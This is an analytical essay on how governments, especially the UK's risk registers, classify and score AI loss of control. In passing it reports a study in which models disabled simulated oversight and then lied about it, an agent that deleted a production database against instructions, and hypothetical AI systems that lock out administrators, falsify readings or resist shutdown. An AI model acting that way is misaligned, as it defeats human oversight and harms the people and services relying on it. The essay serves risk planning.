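# AI loss of control as a wildcard in national risk registers and strategic foresight

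## Wildcards, risk registers and loss of control: what the terms mean

Many governments keep a risk register, a list of the dangers they plan for, such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. Each entry describes a risk, gives its assessed likelihood and impact, and usually names an owner, the ministry or official who has to prepare for it. Governments and international bodies also do strategic foresight, in which they systematically explore several possible futures to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen.

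In recent years, the people who compile national risk registers and do strategic foresight have had to decide how to classify the loss of human control over advanced AI systems. They often treat it as a wildcard, an event they consider unlikely but very damaging, or classify it in a way that doesn't require them to estimate its likelihood. Listing the danger as improbable but catastrophic may bring it a budget and a responsible official, but it may also give everyone a respectable reason to wait. The effect depends largely on what officials mean by "improbable" and which danger they mean by "loss of control".

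### Loss of control and its degrees

The definition with the broadest official backing comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose AI here means models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks.

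A case must meet both parts of the definition to count as loss of control. A model that a criminal steals and directs does not count, because the criminal controls it. A system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off does not count either, because people can reverse the situation without excessive harm or expense. This milder case is a partial loss of control.

The part about cost is new. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps it. That phrase leaves unclear whether control is lost when people can regain it only with enormous effort. The 2026 edition of the report counts that case as loss of control.

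The two current definitions also differ in scope. The Singapore text covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Bengio and colleagues restrict their section to active undermining and treat over-reliance on AI mostly under human autonomy. Two governments could therefore both assess "loss of control" but score different risks, one a sudden event and the other a gradual shift over many years.

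Establishing that people could lose control of an AI system does not establish how much harm would follow. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a program that nobody can delete but that does little would be a nuisance.

Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood of loss of control depends on three conditions, all of which must hold. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate these probabilities, but the overall probability would be the product of the probability of the capabilities, that of the propensity given the capabilities, and that of such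 a deployment given both. If each were 50%, the result would be one in eight. Two experts can therefore both call loss of control "unlikely" for almost entirely different reasons. One may doubt that the capabilities will ever arrive, while the other expects them but trusts that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. New evidence about capabilities would change the first expert's estimate considerably and the second's hardly at all.

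Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to sort the outcomes by degree in the *Loss of Control Playbook* of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 gave enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. The authors used that estimate as a stand-in for severity (how many people the event harms, and how much) and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They arrived at three degrees:

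- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. A coding system wiped a company's production database although its users had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage. People can contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
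- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as an event can be, the extinction of humanity being the main example.

Stix and colleagues took the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control from a 2011 US risk assessment, in which the Department of Homeland Security and its partners counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. None of the 12 scenarios for which Stix and colleagues give costs falls below this line. Eight are Bounded and four are Strict, and they conclude that "loss of control" in the literature does not refer to everyday failures. Read literally, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does cover such failures, because it refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, but Stix and colleagues think its drafters did not intend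 this.

The scheme is useful, but its measurements are rough. Severity and persistence get the same dollar figure for each scenario, so all the points on its two-axis chart fall on one line. Something that causes little damage but cannot be removed, like the harmless program above, has no place on the chart. By the paper's own account, extinction is also easier to price than most outcomes, so more extinction scenarios may have passed the filter.

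One of the Bounded scenarios shows why a recoverable incident and a permanent loss of control need different entries in a register. An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A planner can prepare for this by settling who has the authority to order the shutdown, how hospitals will work on paper, and who decides which port comes back first. If people never managed to pull the systems offline, the recovery plan would be worthless, and only what the government had done beforehand would matter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its whole scheme on this difference. Under that scheme, governments need response plans for situations where regaining control is extremely costly, and investments to prevent those where it is impossible.

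A single entry would also give both the same likelihood and impact scores. Stix and colleagues estimate damages from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens, so a $30 billion incident with a one-in-ten chance has the same expected loss as a $550 trillion catastrophe with a chance of roughly one in 180,000. Scores chosen to cover both would be inaccurate for each.

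### Wildcards and their neighbours

Futurists borrowed the term "wild card" from card games. In 1992 the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in California defined wild cards as developments or events with a relatively low probability and a likely high impact. That is still the common definition, and the Copenhagen institute's *Using the future* (2025) has a chapter on wild cards.

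John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American foresight organisation, brought the term to a wider public with his book *Out of the Blue* (1997). According to *Wild Cards* (2001), a text adapted from the book, a wild card must be global in scope, fast, and beyond the control of any single institution or group, as well as having a low probability and a high impact. It can be good or bad, and the examples listed include a global epidemic and cheap, clean and unlimited energy.

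Petersen distinguishes wild cards from other major surprises mainly by their speed, since a wild card arrives before institutions can respond. Petersen argues that the movement of large numbers of women into paid work in the 1950s was a major surprise with large effects, but not a wild card, because it came slowly enough for families and economies to adjust. Petersen includes artificial intelligence among the trends that could trigger a wild card, not as a wild card itself.

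By that standard, an AI system's sudden escape from human control is a clear wildcard, but a gradual surrender of decisions to machines is not, even if both lead to the same outcome. Futurists have not applied the standard very strictly. Elina Hiltunen reviewed the examples in the literature for a 2006 article in the Journal of Futures Studies and found that many supposed wild cards were gradual changes that people had failed to notice building up.

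The management researchers who took up the idea next were less interested in probability, and the two definitions here don't include the words "low probability". *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation* (Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues, 2004) defined wild cards as sudden and unique incidents that can be turning points in the evolution of a trend. *Venturing into the Wilderness* (Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues, 2009) called them events that are very hard or even impossible to anticipate but that organisations in complex, fast-changing environments should still expect.

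Suppose a government faces fifty unrelated wildcards, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The chance that at least one happens that year is about 40 per cent. An official can therefore be right to dismiss each wildcard as unlikely but still be badly wrong to assume that none will happen.

A weak signal is incomplete information from which an attentive observer might infer that a wildcard is coming. Some writers have used the two terms as synonyms, but a wildcard is the event itself. Mendonça and his co-authors recommended scanning for weak signals to spot the wildcards that people can anticipate, and practising improvisation to prepare for the rest.

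Research on AI has produced a fair number of candidate signals. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses results of this kind as an example of evidence about component capabilities, which falls short of evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Experts dispute how much such a signal should change an official's estimate.

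Tail risk is a term from statistics and finance for the rare, extreme outcomes at the far end of a probability distribution. An analyst needs a distribution to use the term properly. Hydrologists have one for floods because they have long records of river levels and can extrapolate from recorded floods to larger ones. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control, so calling loss of control a tail risk wrongly suggests that someone has measured its distribution.

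Finally, a black swan, an idea from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, is a surprising event with a major effect that people later explain as though they could have seen it coming. The name recalls the Europeans who assumed all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia. Consultants and planners often use "black swan" and "wildcard" interchangeably, but PA Consulting's *Working with wildcards and black swans* makes a sensible distinction between a wildcard, which people can imagine, and a black swan, which has not occurred to them. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018), two futures researchers, point out that this limits preparation, because by definition nobody can analyse the things we do not know that we do not know.

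On this account, loss of control is a poor candidate for a black swan. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the concern decades ago, and an intergovernmental report now has a section on it. Loss of control might still surprise a government that had never read that section, but the people responsible would have failed to pay attention and could not claim that the event was unimaginable.

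### What a register does, and what foresight does

*Assessing risk*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, describes the usual procedure behind a risk register. A manager identifies a risk, estimates its probability, computes the expected loss in money, and then makes plans for the risks that turn out to be substantial. The steps after the estimate all depend on the probability. A government does this for the whole country, and its ranking determines which risks get an owner, who must then answer for the state of preparations.

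Many governments present their risk assessments as a matrix, a grid that places each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of impact. Bands are convenient because few people can defend the difference between a probability of 3 per cent and one of 4, but they hide large differences between risks in the highest impact band. In a matrix where each impact band is ten times as costly as the one below and the highest begins at $10 billion, a $20 billion flood and human extinction, priced at $550 trillion, both go into the highest band, and only likelihood separates them. If the flood has one chance in twenty and extinction one in ten thousand (probabilities invented for illustration), the flood ranks higher, although its expected loss is $1 billion and that of extinction is $55 billion. The matrix works well for most ordinary emergencies and worst for dangers with a small probability and no upper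 limit on the damage, which is how many people describe loss of control.

A second limitation of a matrix is that it has no cell for a risk without a likelihood estimate. Officials who cannot or will not estimate the likelihood must either choose a band anyway or leave the risk off the matrix and put it in another document.

Foresight avoids this problem because it doesn't need the number. Its practitioners write a few contrasting scenarios, or stories about the future, and ask how a plan would fare in each. The EPSC's *Strategic foresight primer*, a guide from the European Commission's former in-house think tank, recommends using as few scenarios as will serve, since four or more can overwhelm people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was already exploring alternative scenarios for the economy and the environment in the 1960s and 1970s, and it set up a futures programme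 for decision makers in 1990. *Playing the Wild Card* adds wildcards to an existing set of scenarios to deepen understanding of those scenarios, not to replace them.

A plan for a power failure might rely on engineers trusting the readings in the control room. A workshop can expose this weakness within minutes by imagining that an AI system falsifies the readings, and the exercise works whether the probability of that happening is one in ten or one in a million. The drawback of working without a probability is that nobody leaves the workshop with a legal duty to fix the control room. Planners tend to go back to the futures they already expect. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, a US Forest Service publication, observes that long-term planning and policymaking rarely account for wild cards and typically assume that existing trends will continue.

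The choice of catastrophes for the workshop may also be biased. The EPSC primer warns against stories that are all good or all bad, on the grounds that people learn nothing from them. That is reasonable advice for teaching, but it favours recoverable AI incidents over irreversible ones.

### Four meanings of "low likelihood"

An official who writes "low likelihood" next to a danger may mean that someone has examined the evidence and reached a low estimate, or at least has reasons that a critic can examine. For loss of control, sceptical experts argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it gets far. Such an entry can be wrong, but it can be corrected, and if it gives a figure, anyone can multiply that by the size of the loss to see whether the danger still deserves funding.

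The same words can also be used when there is no estimate. Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control is a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and do not estimate that likelihood. The 2025 edition had reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that warranted attention because of the severity. Averaging those views would give a number that few of the experts held. If a form requires a likelihood band and someone enters the lowest because the likelihood is unknown, later readers cannot tell that the entry means "we do not know" rather than "probably not".

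A low score can also mean that a danger lies beyond the period a register covers, however seriously the assessors take it. Suppose an analyst gives an event a 1 per cent chance within two years and a 20 per cent chance within fifteen. A register with a two-year horizon will correctly show 1 per cent. But if preparations would take ten years, the entry will become alarming only when it is too late to start them. The official literature describes loss of control in somewhat similar terms. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of it, that decisions taken now would shape whether future systems did, and that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation.

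The event may also never have happened. The interim report of 2024 called loss-of-control scenarios hypothetical because the general-purpose AI systems of the time did not exhibit them. The absence of past cases is evidence that an event is unlikely, but the evidence is weak when the record is short. At the conventional 95 per cent level of confidence, 300 years without the event under comparable conditions make an annual probability much above 1 per cent hard to believe, while three years rule out only annual probabilities above 63 per cent. Capable AI agents have been in wide use for much closer to three years than 300, and they change from one year to the next, so even those few years are not really comparable.

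These meanings call for different responses, so a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot know which response to ask for. A small estimate may justify spending little, but if there is no estimate, it is worth paying someone to produce one. A distant date is a reason to start early on whatever takes longest. When there is no precedent, an assessor mostly needs to look for evidence other than a count of past events.

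Many official documents do not use the word "wildcard", so the word does not help show how they treat loss of control. The section on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* never uses it, and its phrase "uncertain likelihood" differs in meaning from the "low probability" in the futurists' definition. Each official treatment of loss of control therefore has to be judged by whether it gave the danger a likelihood, for what period and by what method, and whether anyone then had to act on it.

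## The United Kingdom: an acute register, a chronic-risk analysis and a separate AI register

British officials could put loss of control in any of three documents, each with its own method. The National Risk Register (NRR) lists sudden emergencies and assigns each a likelihood. The Chronic Risks Analysis describes long-term problems without assigning likelihoods. Ministers say loss of control is in the third document, a register of AI risks at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

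### How a risk gets into the National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (NRR, 2025) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and gives the fullest public account of its method. Officials first ask experts in ministries, the devolved governments, universities and industry what could go wrong. A risk qualifies if it would substantially damage the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which assesses its likelihood and impact. An entry therefore needs a part of government willing to write the scenario and defend the estimates.

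The scenario is a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have discarded "highly unlikely" variations. An AI system that locks administrators out of hospitals and ports, like the one in Apollo Research's playbook, would be a fairly ordinary example. Officials would probably discard human extinction before scoring it, because many of them would consider it highly unlikely. Officials can write more than one scenario for a risk if the versions require different planning, as they do for national and regional power failures. The existing rules would therefore allow separate entries for recoverable and irreversible loss of control, provided officials didn't discard the irreversible version as highly unlikely.

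Owners then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years (previously two, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*), and owners base the estimate on data, modelling and expert analysis. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period for attacks is two years because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Analysts assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into a single percentage.

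Both kinds of estimate fall into the same five bands, which the government kept in 2026 and local planners also use. The third column below gives the labels from the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), and the fourth gives the nearest terms on the yardstick British intelligence analysts use to define words such as "unlikely".

| Score | Chance within the period | Local label | Intelligence yardstick |
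|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | very low | remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | low | remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | medium | remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | high | highly unlikely |
| 5 | over 25% | very high | from unlikely to almost certain |

A pandemic, which the government puts at 5–25 per cent, therefore has a "high" likelihood in one official vocabulary and is "highly unlikely" in another. An expert who gave loss of control a 10 per cent chance within five years could correctly use either phrase. (The scenario writers who discard "highly unlikely" variations cannot be using the intelligence yardstick, or they would have to discard most of the register. The published method gives no figure for what they do use.)

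The top band starts as low as 25 per cent because, as the UK government notes, every risk in the NSRA is a relatively low-likelihood event. In the 2025 edition, an accident on a large passenger ship and a fire or explosion at an onshore fuel pipeline each had a likelihood below 0.2 per cent. Much of the register would count as wildcards on probability alone, so low likelihood would not by itself be a reason to leave out loss of control.

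It is less clear which assessment period would apply. The method assesses accidents and hazards over five years and threats by malign actors over two. An AI system that undermines human control in pursuit of a goal nobody meant to give it fits neither category well. No person intended the damage, which suggests an accident, but the system works against the people trying to stop it, as an attacker would. The choice of period can change the score. An event with a 2.1 per cent chance each year has a chance of about 4 per cent over two years, which scores 3, and about 10 per cent over five, which scores 4.

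Apart from the short period it covers, the method for assessing attacks would suit loss of control rather well. It considers intent, capability and vulnerability, which correspond closely to Bengio and colleagues' three conditions of propensity, capabilities and deployment. Analysts would need evidence about how models behave instead of intelligence about what terrorists plan, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, could supply some of it. The estimate would be rough, as are estimates of what a hostile state will do in the next two years.

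The owner also scores the impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. A single overall score combines them. In the 2025 edition the top band begins above 1,000 deaths, above 2,000 casualties, or at a cost in the tens of billions of pounds. *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition means up to 200 deaths and up to 400 casualties. Those are the same limits as in 2025, which suggests the scale has not changed.

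Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the submission, looking for missing information, uncertainty and inconsistent scores. Finally, officials plot the risk as a dot on a matrix with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Each score has a confidence rating, and on the risk's own page, lines extending from the dot show how uncertain its position is.

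Those lines can be very long. According to Muncaster, the new entry for a widespread digital outage has a likelihood from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The British format can therefore show a risk about which officials are very unsure. Bengio and colleagues judge that loss of control has an "uncertain likelihood", which would make it hard to place the dot, but officials could still draw the lines.

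### The ceiling on the impact scale

Suppose one disaster would kill 1,500 people and has a 10 per cent chance of happening within five years, while another would kill 10 million and has a 0.1 per cent chance. Both get the top impact score because both would kill more than 1,000 people. The first ranks higher because it scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1. Yet the first has an expected loss of 150 deaths, compared with 10,000 for the second. Even if the second were fifty times less likely, its expected loss would still be greater.

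The upper limits of the first four fatality bands are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before. If officials continued the series, the fifth band would end at 5,000 deaths, 10 million deaths would fall in band 10, and the death of everyone in the country would fall in band 11. The likelihood bands also rise by a factor of five, so adding the two scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. On the extended scale, the smaller disaster would score 5 + 4 = 9 and the larger one 10 + 1 = 11, which puts them in the right order. In this example, the ranking is wrong because the impact scale stops at 5, and adding rows to the matrix would fix it.

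The likelihood scale has a similar problem at the bottom. An official who put the chance of loss of control at 0.15 per cent and one who put it at one in ten million would both score it 1.

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox Jr. made the general case against such grids in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. He argued that when more severe events are also rarer, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random choices.

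An example from the top row of the British matrix illustrates that last claim. A third disaster, with 100,000 deaths and a 2 per cent chance, would fall between the other two and have an expected loss of 2,000 deaths. The matrix ranks the three by likelihood alone, so the 1,500-death disaster comes first and the 10-million-death disaster last. Ranking them by expected loss reverses the order. Following the matrix would therefore get every pairwise comparison wrong, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would get half of them right on average.

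In 2026 a pandemic and a failure of the water infrastructure are in the same cell of the matrix, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25 per cent, so a reader of the matrix alone could not tell which is worse, or by how much. Their scenarios are very different. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and the UK government expects it to strain health and social care for several years. The water scenario was rated catastrophic because of its effects on essential services. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a professional body for people who keep organisations running in a crisis, describes the two as the most severe risks facing the country.

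People who work with registers can reasonably reply that a register serves emergency planning and was never meant to rank expected losses. The Cabinet Office's press release on the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), describes the NRR as a planning tool that is not intended as a prediction. Officials choose scenarios partly so that planners can prepare for consequences that many causes share. After a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths, an emergency planner will already be short of mortuary space, generators and drinking water, so a finer scale above that point would not change the local plan much.

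The defence is weaker when people use the matrix to set priorities, as the government encourages them to do. The UK government's guide lists the country's "most significant" risks, chosen by likelihood and impact, and recommends that practitioners use the common scales to compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions. The ceiling does little harm to someone planning the response to an emergency, but it can seriously mislead a minister deciding which catastrophe to spend money on preventing.

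### The editions of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition lists 89 risks under nine themes, from terrorism to plant pests. None of the risk titles mentions AI or loss of control. AI appears in a short passage on chronic risks, where the UK government writes that advances in AI have implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". It gives two examples, misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which is the kind of emergency that the rest of the register covers.

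The newest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, 95 in all. The Cabinet Office counts seven additions and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, which accounts for the rise from 89. Oddly, the press release and the guide between them seem to describe eight additions:

- cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems;
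- other disruption to data infrastructure;
- a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024;
- interference in the democratic process;
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system;
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

AI is part of the official reason for several of these. The Cabinet Office links the three cyberattacks to AI's growing sophistication and spread. The UK government explains in its guide that AI can automate and speed up attacks and let less skilled people carry them out. In all of these accounts, a person or a state uses the AI. In the water scenario Muncaster describes, the company loses control in the everyday sense because it can no longer see or operate its own systems. But an attacker has taken them over, so the scenario does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition.

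None of the announced additions is a loss-of-control scenario, and neither the guide nor the press release mentions one. The 2026 register could still contain such an entry or passage, since neither document lists all 95 risks.

The classified NSRA may contain something on loss of control that the public register does not. Officials leave some highly sensitive areas out of the public register and combine others into groups, each shown as a single dot at the average of the group's scores. The 2025 edition, for example, has one dot for all cyberattacks on infrastructure. An extreme scenario in such a group would hardly show. When an MP asked about the register in February 2026, the minister did not say whether the classified version covered loss of control and referred instead to DSIT.

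Including a risk in the register is useful even when its score is wrong, because officials then have a score to correct, as the water entry shows. A failure of the water infrastructure was in the lowest impact band on the 2025 matrix. Eighteen months later it was in the highest, because further analysis had found much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. The first score was badly mistaken, but it was written down, a department was responsible for it, and it was later corrected.

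### The Chronic Risks Analysis

British officials define acute risks as discrete events that may need an emergency response, and chronic risks as continuing challenges that gradually erode security, the economy or ways of life. The NRR last included chronic risks in 2020. In July 2025 the government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks under seven themes. The risks include climate change, antimicrobial resistance, fraud and the "impacts from use and capability" of AI.

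The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science devised a new method for the chronic-risk analysis because they considered probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic, enduring problems. A question such as "what is the chance of climate change in the next five years?" has no useful answer. They gathered evidence on the current state of each risk, used existing government scenarios and new workshops to explore how it might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks would affect one another. The result is strategic foresight in the sense used earlier, and the chapter on AI contains no likelihood estimates.

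The UK government also gives organisations instructions for running their own workshop. Participants pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, and follow one scenario from a year ahead to twenty years and beyond. Nobody may reject an idea as too improbable during the brainstorming. The facilitator should, however, steer the group away from "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives". Like the European Commission's primer, this instruction favours recoverable incidents. A group following these rules could still propose a loss-of-control scenario.

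The four-page AI chapter concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition of the risk includes rapid advances "outpacing safety measures", misuse, and disruption to society and the economy. The chapter says AI systems may make biased decisions because of biases in their training data, and malicious people may corrupt that data. Criminals may use AI for fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and child abuse material. Employers may automate jobs, reducing employment and tax revenue. A longer-term concern is an arms race between countries that makes international agreement on misuse harder to reach.

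The chapter never mentions loss of control. The phrase about safety measures comes closest, but the chapter doesn't describe what would happen if capabilities did outpace those measures. It lists AISI's testing of advanced systems among the mitigations without connecting it to any scenario in which a system escapes oversight. A diagram at the end of the chapter links AI to two acute risks in which people use AI to do harm, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

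The chapter misses an opportunity by leaving out the gradual surrender of control that the *Singapore Consensus* includes, which is exactly what a chronic-risk method is for. Nobody could say when it happened, and estimating its likelihood over five years would reveal little. Covering it would not have required any speculation about machines that resist shutdown. A sudden escape, by contrast, is a discrete event that calls for an emergency response, so it is an acute risk by the government's own definitions. Classifying all of AI as a chronic risk puts sudden escape in a document that has no emergency plans.

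The two British documents are connected, however. According to the UK government's guide, the owners of acute risks must provide evidence at every update of the NSRA and the NRR of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in their events and worsen them. The owner of the power-failure entry, for example, has to consider how AI affects power failures. This rule is sensible, and an energy official might well come to consider loss of control by following it. But the rule starts from emergencies already in the register, so no owner has to consider new ones that AI could cause.

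### The register at the science department

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the NRR would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a minister of state there, replied five days later in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government keeps all the risks in the NRR under review, that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covers it. He did not say whether the next edition would include the scenarios, but added that DSIT has an AI risk register for "the full spectrum of AI risks", from national security to the economy, and that this register includes them.

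The answer shows that someone in government has written more than one scenario for the danger and that DSIT holds them, so British officials do not dismiss it as science fiction. Neither of the public documents would lead a reader to expect this much.

Jarvis did not say how likely DSIT thinks the scenarios are, over what period it assesses them, or whether it estimates a likelihood at all. He also described no scenario, so an outsider cannot tell whether DSIT means a system that engineers would need a week to remove or one that nobody could ever remove. AI is a chronic risk in the NRR, but the UK government does not include chronic risks among the register's assessed entries, and in 2025 AI had only a paragraph and a line in a table, without a scenario or a score. Of the British documents, only DSIT's register is known to address loss of control by name.

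There are good arguments for keeping the scenarios in DSIT's register. DSIT is AISI's parent department, so the people who test the models are close to the people who keep the register. A specialist register can hold twenty AI scenarios where a national one would have room for one or two, and DSIT can revise them whenever a new model changes the risks. Officials can now also update risks in the NSRA as often as they need to, but a change there still has to reach other departments and the public edition. The arguments against doing so are about who sees the scenarios and who has to act on them.

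### Owners, readers and local plans

Each risk in the NRR has an owning department, which assesses the risk, submits it to expert challenge, reassesses it as evidence changes and sets out the capabilities the country would need to respond and recover. The AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis names no owning department, and the UK government cautions that the mitigations in the document may not represent current policy. For loss of control, DSIT is the obvious owner because it keeps the AI register. But an irreversible or very costly incident would involve the electricity grid, hospitals, the police and the armed forces, which other departments oversee. Jarvis did not say whether those departments have agreed to do anything about DSIT's scenarios.

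An entry in the national register also reaches local emergency planners. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 obliges the main local responders to assess the risk of emergencies, as the London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* explains. In England they do this through 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies. The forums can use the classified NSRA as well as the NRR, and each produces a register for its own area. Staffordshire's matrix of April 2026 places its numbered risks using the national likelihood bands, so local planners already understand the scale used for a national entry.

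The health service works in a similar way. NHS England's *Risk management*, a paper on the organisation's own risks, describes the NRR as the guide for its emergency-preparedness assessments. In March 2026 NHS England's board asked how the priorities for preparedness matched the organisation's own risk registers, because one of those registers included cyber risk but not a pandemic. *Risk management* explains that the NRR covers the whole country, while NHS England's registers cover the organisation. A danger can therefore be prominent in one official register and absent from another for purely administrative reasons, and staff who consult only one may miss it.

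The same problem could affect loss of control. The UK government's 2026 guide gives examples of local priorities from each forum in England. The closest to AI are cyber security in Gloucestershire, digital resilience in Nottinghamshire and "increasing reliance on technology" in the Thames Valley. It is not evident how an emergency planner in one of those places would come across DSIT's scenarios.

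When preparing for the consequences of a recoverable incident, local planners lose fairly little from the lack of a register entry for AI loss of control. A county council cannot stop an AI system from copying itself to a data centre abroad, but it can keep care homes supplied with water and electricity, and the national register already has entries for losing either. The UK government also advises operators of critical infrastructure to consider what would happen if power and water failed at the same time, which is good preparation for an AI incident that affects several systems at once.

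They lose more if the cause changes the response. Engineers who restore a grid after a storm can trust their instruments and don't expect the storm to interfere with the repairs. If an AI system were falsifying readings or resisting removal, they would need to know before reconnecting anything, and they would need someone with the authority to order a data centre offline. These are mostly jobs for central government. An acute entry would give officials a reason to assign them and test them in an exercise, although it would not guarantee either.

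A department can run its own risk register and still publish it. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published the latest edition of its register, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which covers health emergencies over the next five years and is designed to complement the NRR. DSIT could publish a similar register for AI, leaving out whatever would help an attacker. It may have to leave out more than it would for floods or measles, since a detailed AI scenario might reveal weaknesses in infrastructure or commercial information about a developer's models. But an entry could still give the likelihood band, the period and a two-sentence scenario without revealing much.

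In the UK government's foreword to the 2025 register, Pat McFadden, then the responsible minister, wrote that greater transparency lets people scrutinise the assessments and challenge the government to do things differently. Jarvis did not say whether DSIT's register is public. Without at least a published summary, outside experts cannot tell whether DSIT has scored loss of control, or argue that the score is too high or too low.

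## The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds the annual meeting in Davos, ranks global risks using an opinion survey, whereas British officials score risks in private and attach each score to a written scenario. Every year the Forum asks business people, academics, officials and campaigners how severe they expect about thirty global risks to be, and it publishes the ranking in January. In the 2026 edition, AI ranks 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten.

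The Forum did not ask experts for a probability, and the AI entry they rated covers much more than loss of control. A minister reading the report quickly would probably still conclude that experts think AI is unlikely to do serious harm soon. The experts may think so, but their ratings do not show it.

### How the Forum makes the ranking

*The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) draws on a survey that ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025. The Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after discarding empty forms, duplicates and those completed in under two minutes. Of these respondents, 38 per cent worked in business, 24 per cent in academia, 13 per cent in civil society, and 10 per cent each in government and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America.

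Respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, once for a two-year period and once for ten years. The Forum asked them to consider the effects on populations, the economy and environmental resources worldwide. It then ranked the risks by their simple average scores, so a computer scientist's rating of AI risk counted as much as a banker's.

The phrase "likely impact" allows two readings. A respondent can rate how bad a risk would be if it happened, or how much harm to expect from it within the period, which brings in its probability. The results suggest that many people do the latter. The release of biological, chemical or nuclear hazards comes 28th over two years, behind inflation (21st) and online harms such as cyber-bullying (12th). Hardly anyone can believe that a nuclear war would be less severe than a few years of rising prices. Asteroid strikes share an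 entry with earthquakes and volcanoes, and that entry comes last over ten years. (Some respondents may have had a leak at a chemical plant or an ordinary earthquake in mind, since the same entries cover those too.)

A low rank can therefore mean that respondents think a risk is mild or that they think it is unlikely, and nobody can tell which from the results. The British register has separate scores for impact and likelihood.

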